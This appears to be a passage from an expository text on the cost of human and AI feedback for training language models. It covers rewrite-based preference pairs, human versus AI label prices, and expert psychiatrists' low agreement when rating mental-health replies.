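Training on rewrites of disliked passages probably produces a better model than training on plain comparisons. A language model rewrote the passages one at a time, and each new version became the preferred half of a training pair. Based on human judges' choices, the resulting model had an Elo score of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on plain comparisons. This gap means that the first model should win about 73% of direct contests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

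CH-Wang and colleagues also calculate that their method is more than nine times as fast per training pair, because each highlighted comparison yields about ten pairs instead of one. They rightly warn against relying on this count. When they cut the rewritten pairs from 1,303 to 277, the score fell only from 1634 to 1620, so most of the extra pairs, though they took almost no additional work, added very little.

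### Human and AI labels at market prices

Money can also measure the cost of replacing the annotator with a program, which seconds of human time cannot. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a human comparison of two summaries cost 67 cents and an AI one 6 cents. The human estimate was based on an average of 304 words for a document and two summaries, at about 11 cents per 50 words, the average of the lowest and highest rates on a Google Cloud price list. Those two rates would give 55 and 78 cents. The AI estimate covered running GPT-4 twice on each pair, with the order of the summaries reversed the second time.

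The paper states that its estimate leaves out annotator training, the higher price of experts and the cost of setting up the AI labelling. The 67 cents was calculated from a price list, but Raghavendra and colleagues later cited it as what the human labels had actually cost.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the price of an AI label at less than 1 cent. The ratio of human to AI label prices has grown from about 11 to more than 100, though people's reading speed has not fallen comparably since 2023.

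In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on comparisons made by people or by AI, matching the two sources by cost. For the AI data, one model wrote conversations with two possible replies, and another judged each pair 32 times. This cost about 1 cent per pair for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. They assumed a human pair cost $1.30, so $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 AI pairs for helpfulness.

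AI data did at least as well as human data at every matched budget, from $100 to $1,000. The researchers also spent the equivalent of $13,000 on 10,000 human pairs. With that larger set, the best human source beat the best AI result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but human data still did worse on summaries for all three.

Price explains only part of this. The AI summaries reached most of their benefit by $100, which buys about 5,000 pairs, while 10,000 human pairs still did worse. AI data would therefore have done better on that task even at the same price per pair. The sources also differed in who had written the texts, so the result doesn't isolate the value of a human judgement. A program also scored the final models, and it agreed with two human readers on 66% to 78% of sampled cases, about as often as the readers agreed with each other.

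The assumed $1.30 is uncertain too. It comes from a 2022 project that spent at least $60,000 on crowd workers who tried to provoke a model into harmful replies. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but any reversal would fall outside that range. On helpfulness, 10,000 human pairs would have to cost 10 cents each or less to match the price of the best AI data, at most $1,000. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that its own human comparisons cost 10 to 70 cents each.

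Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixing the two sources. When they spent 99% of the money on human data, the training set still contained about 1.3 AI pairs for every human one. No mixture had a better average result than the better source alone.

### Paying for experts

A laboratory might pay experts more because it expects their answers to be more reliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether psychiatrists agree about the quality of AI replies to people with mental-health problems. Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session on the rating scales, with practice examples and discussion. Each then rated 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

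The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, the topics on which a laboratory would most want expert advice.

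The psychiatrists' disagreements followed a pattern. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 for clarity about the limits of AI, and wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it enough that the reply didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional. Both understood the scale but wanted different things from the AI.

More training would take little time. The session used 4.5 hours of the psychiatrists' time in total, or 15 seconds for each reply that each of them rated. But Jafari and colleagues doubt that extending it would help, since longer discussion might produce agreement only because people conform to the group.

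Hiring more experts would make the average rating more stable. If additional psychiatrists differed as much as these three, the standard formula for averaged ratings implies that each reply would need nine raters to reach a reliability of 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent. The question about AI's limits would need 32 raters. A laboratory would then pay 9 or 32 times the price of a single rating, and the average still might not match any psychiatrist's view of good care.

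The study reports no wages and has no comparison group of ordinary workers, so it can't show whether experts agree more than cheaper annotators do. It does show that experts can disagree even after a training session. Experts may still be worth the money because they notice dangerous mistakes that others would miss.

Asking a narrower question may improve agreement more. Wu and colleagues' crowd workers agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant or repetitive. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the psychiatrists' correlations, and checking a fact against a passage is an easier task. But the same workers, at the same pay, agreed less when they compared whole answers.

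### When money misleads

Wages differ greatly between employers and countries. Annotators in the hate-speech study earned £9 an hour, or about $12, so Wu and colleagues' six-minute task would have cost $1.20 at that rate instead of $1.65. Just over half of InstructGPT's annotators lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. A laboratory can lower its cost per label by hiring where wages are lower, without reducing the work each label takes.

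If the same people provide both feedback types for the same hourly wage, the wage cancels out of the cost ratio, so comparing the types by money gives the same ranking as comparing them by time. The rankings can differ when the types need people who earn different wages. Suppose one written answer teaches a model as much as five marked ones (an invented figure). Writing takes 15 minutes and marking takes 6, so at equal wages a written answer costs 2.5 times as much as a marked one and is better value. If the writers are specialists who earn three times as much as the markers, a written answer costs 7.5 times as much, and marking is better value.

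Flat or negotiated rates can also hide differences in work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that a comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, a thirtyfold range, while the estimated price varied only sevenfold. Some of the paper's authors labelled data as unpaid volunteers during an effort that lasted about nine months. Their labels nominally cost nothing, which makes information per dollar infinite for every type of feedback a volunteer gives, so cost per unit of information can't be used to rank those types.

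Prices also go out of date, sometimes before the research appears. Banerjee and colleagues based their AI costs on a supplier's public price list, but the supplier had changed the list by the time they wrote the paper, so they cited an archived copy.

A laboratory with a fixed budget can fairly reply that money is what limits it. If specialists charge three times as much, ignoring their wage will leave it with a worse model. Money is also the only one of the five units that can combine wages, platform fees and the cost of running an AI judge. The dangers arise mainly when a laboratory uses another laboratory's prices or treats its own low prices as proof that the work is easy. A laboratory that knows its current prices can reasonably rank feedback types by them, but other laboratories also need to know how long the work took, such as the six minutes behind Wu and colleagues' $1.65.
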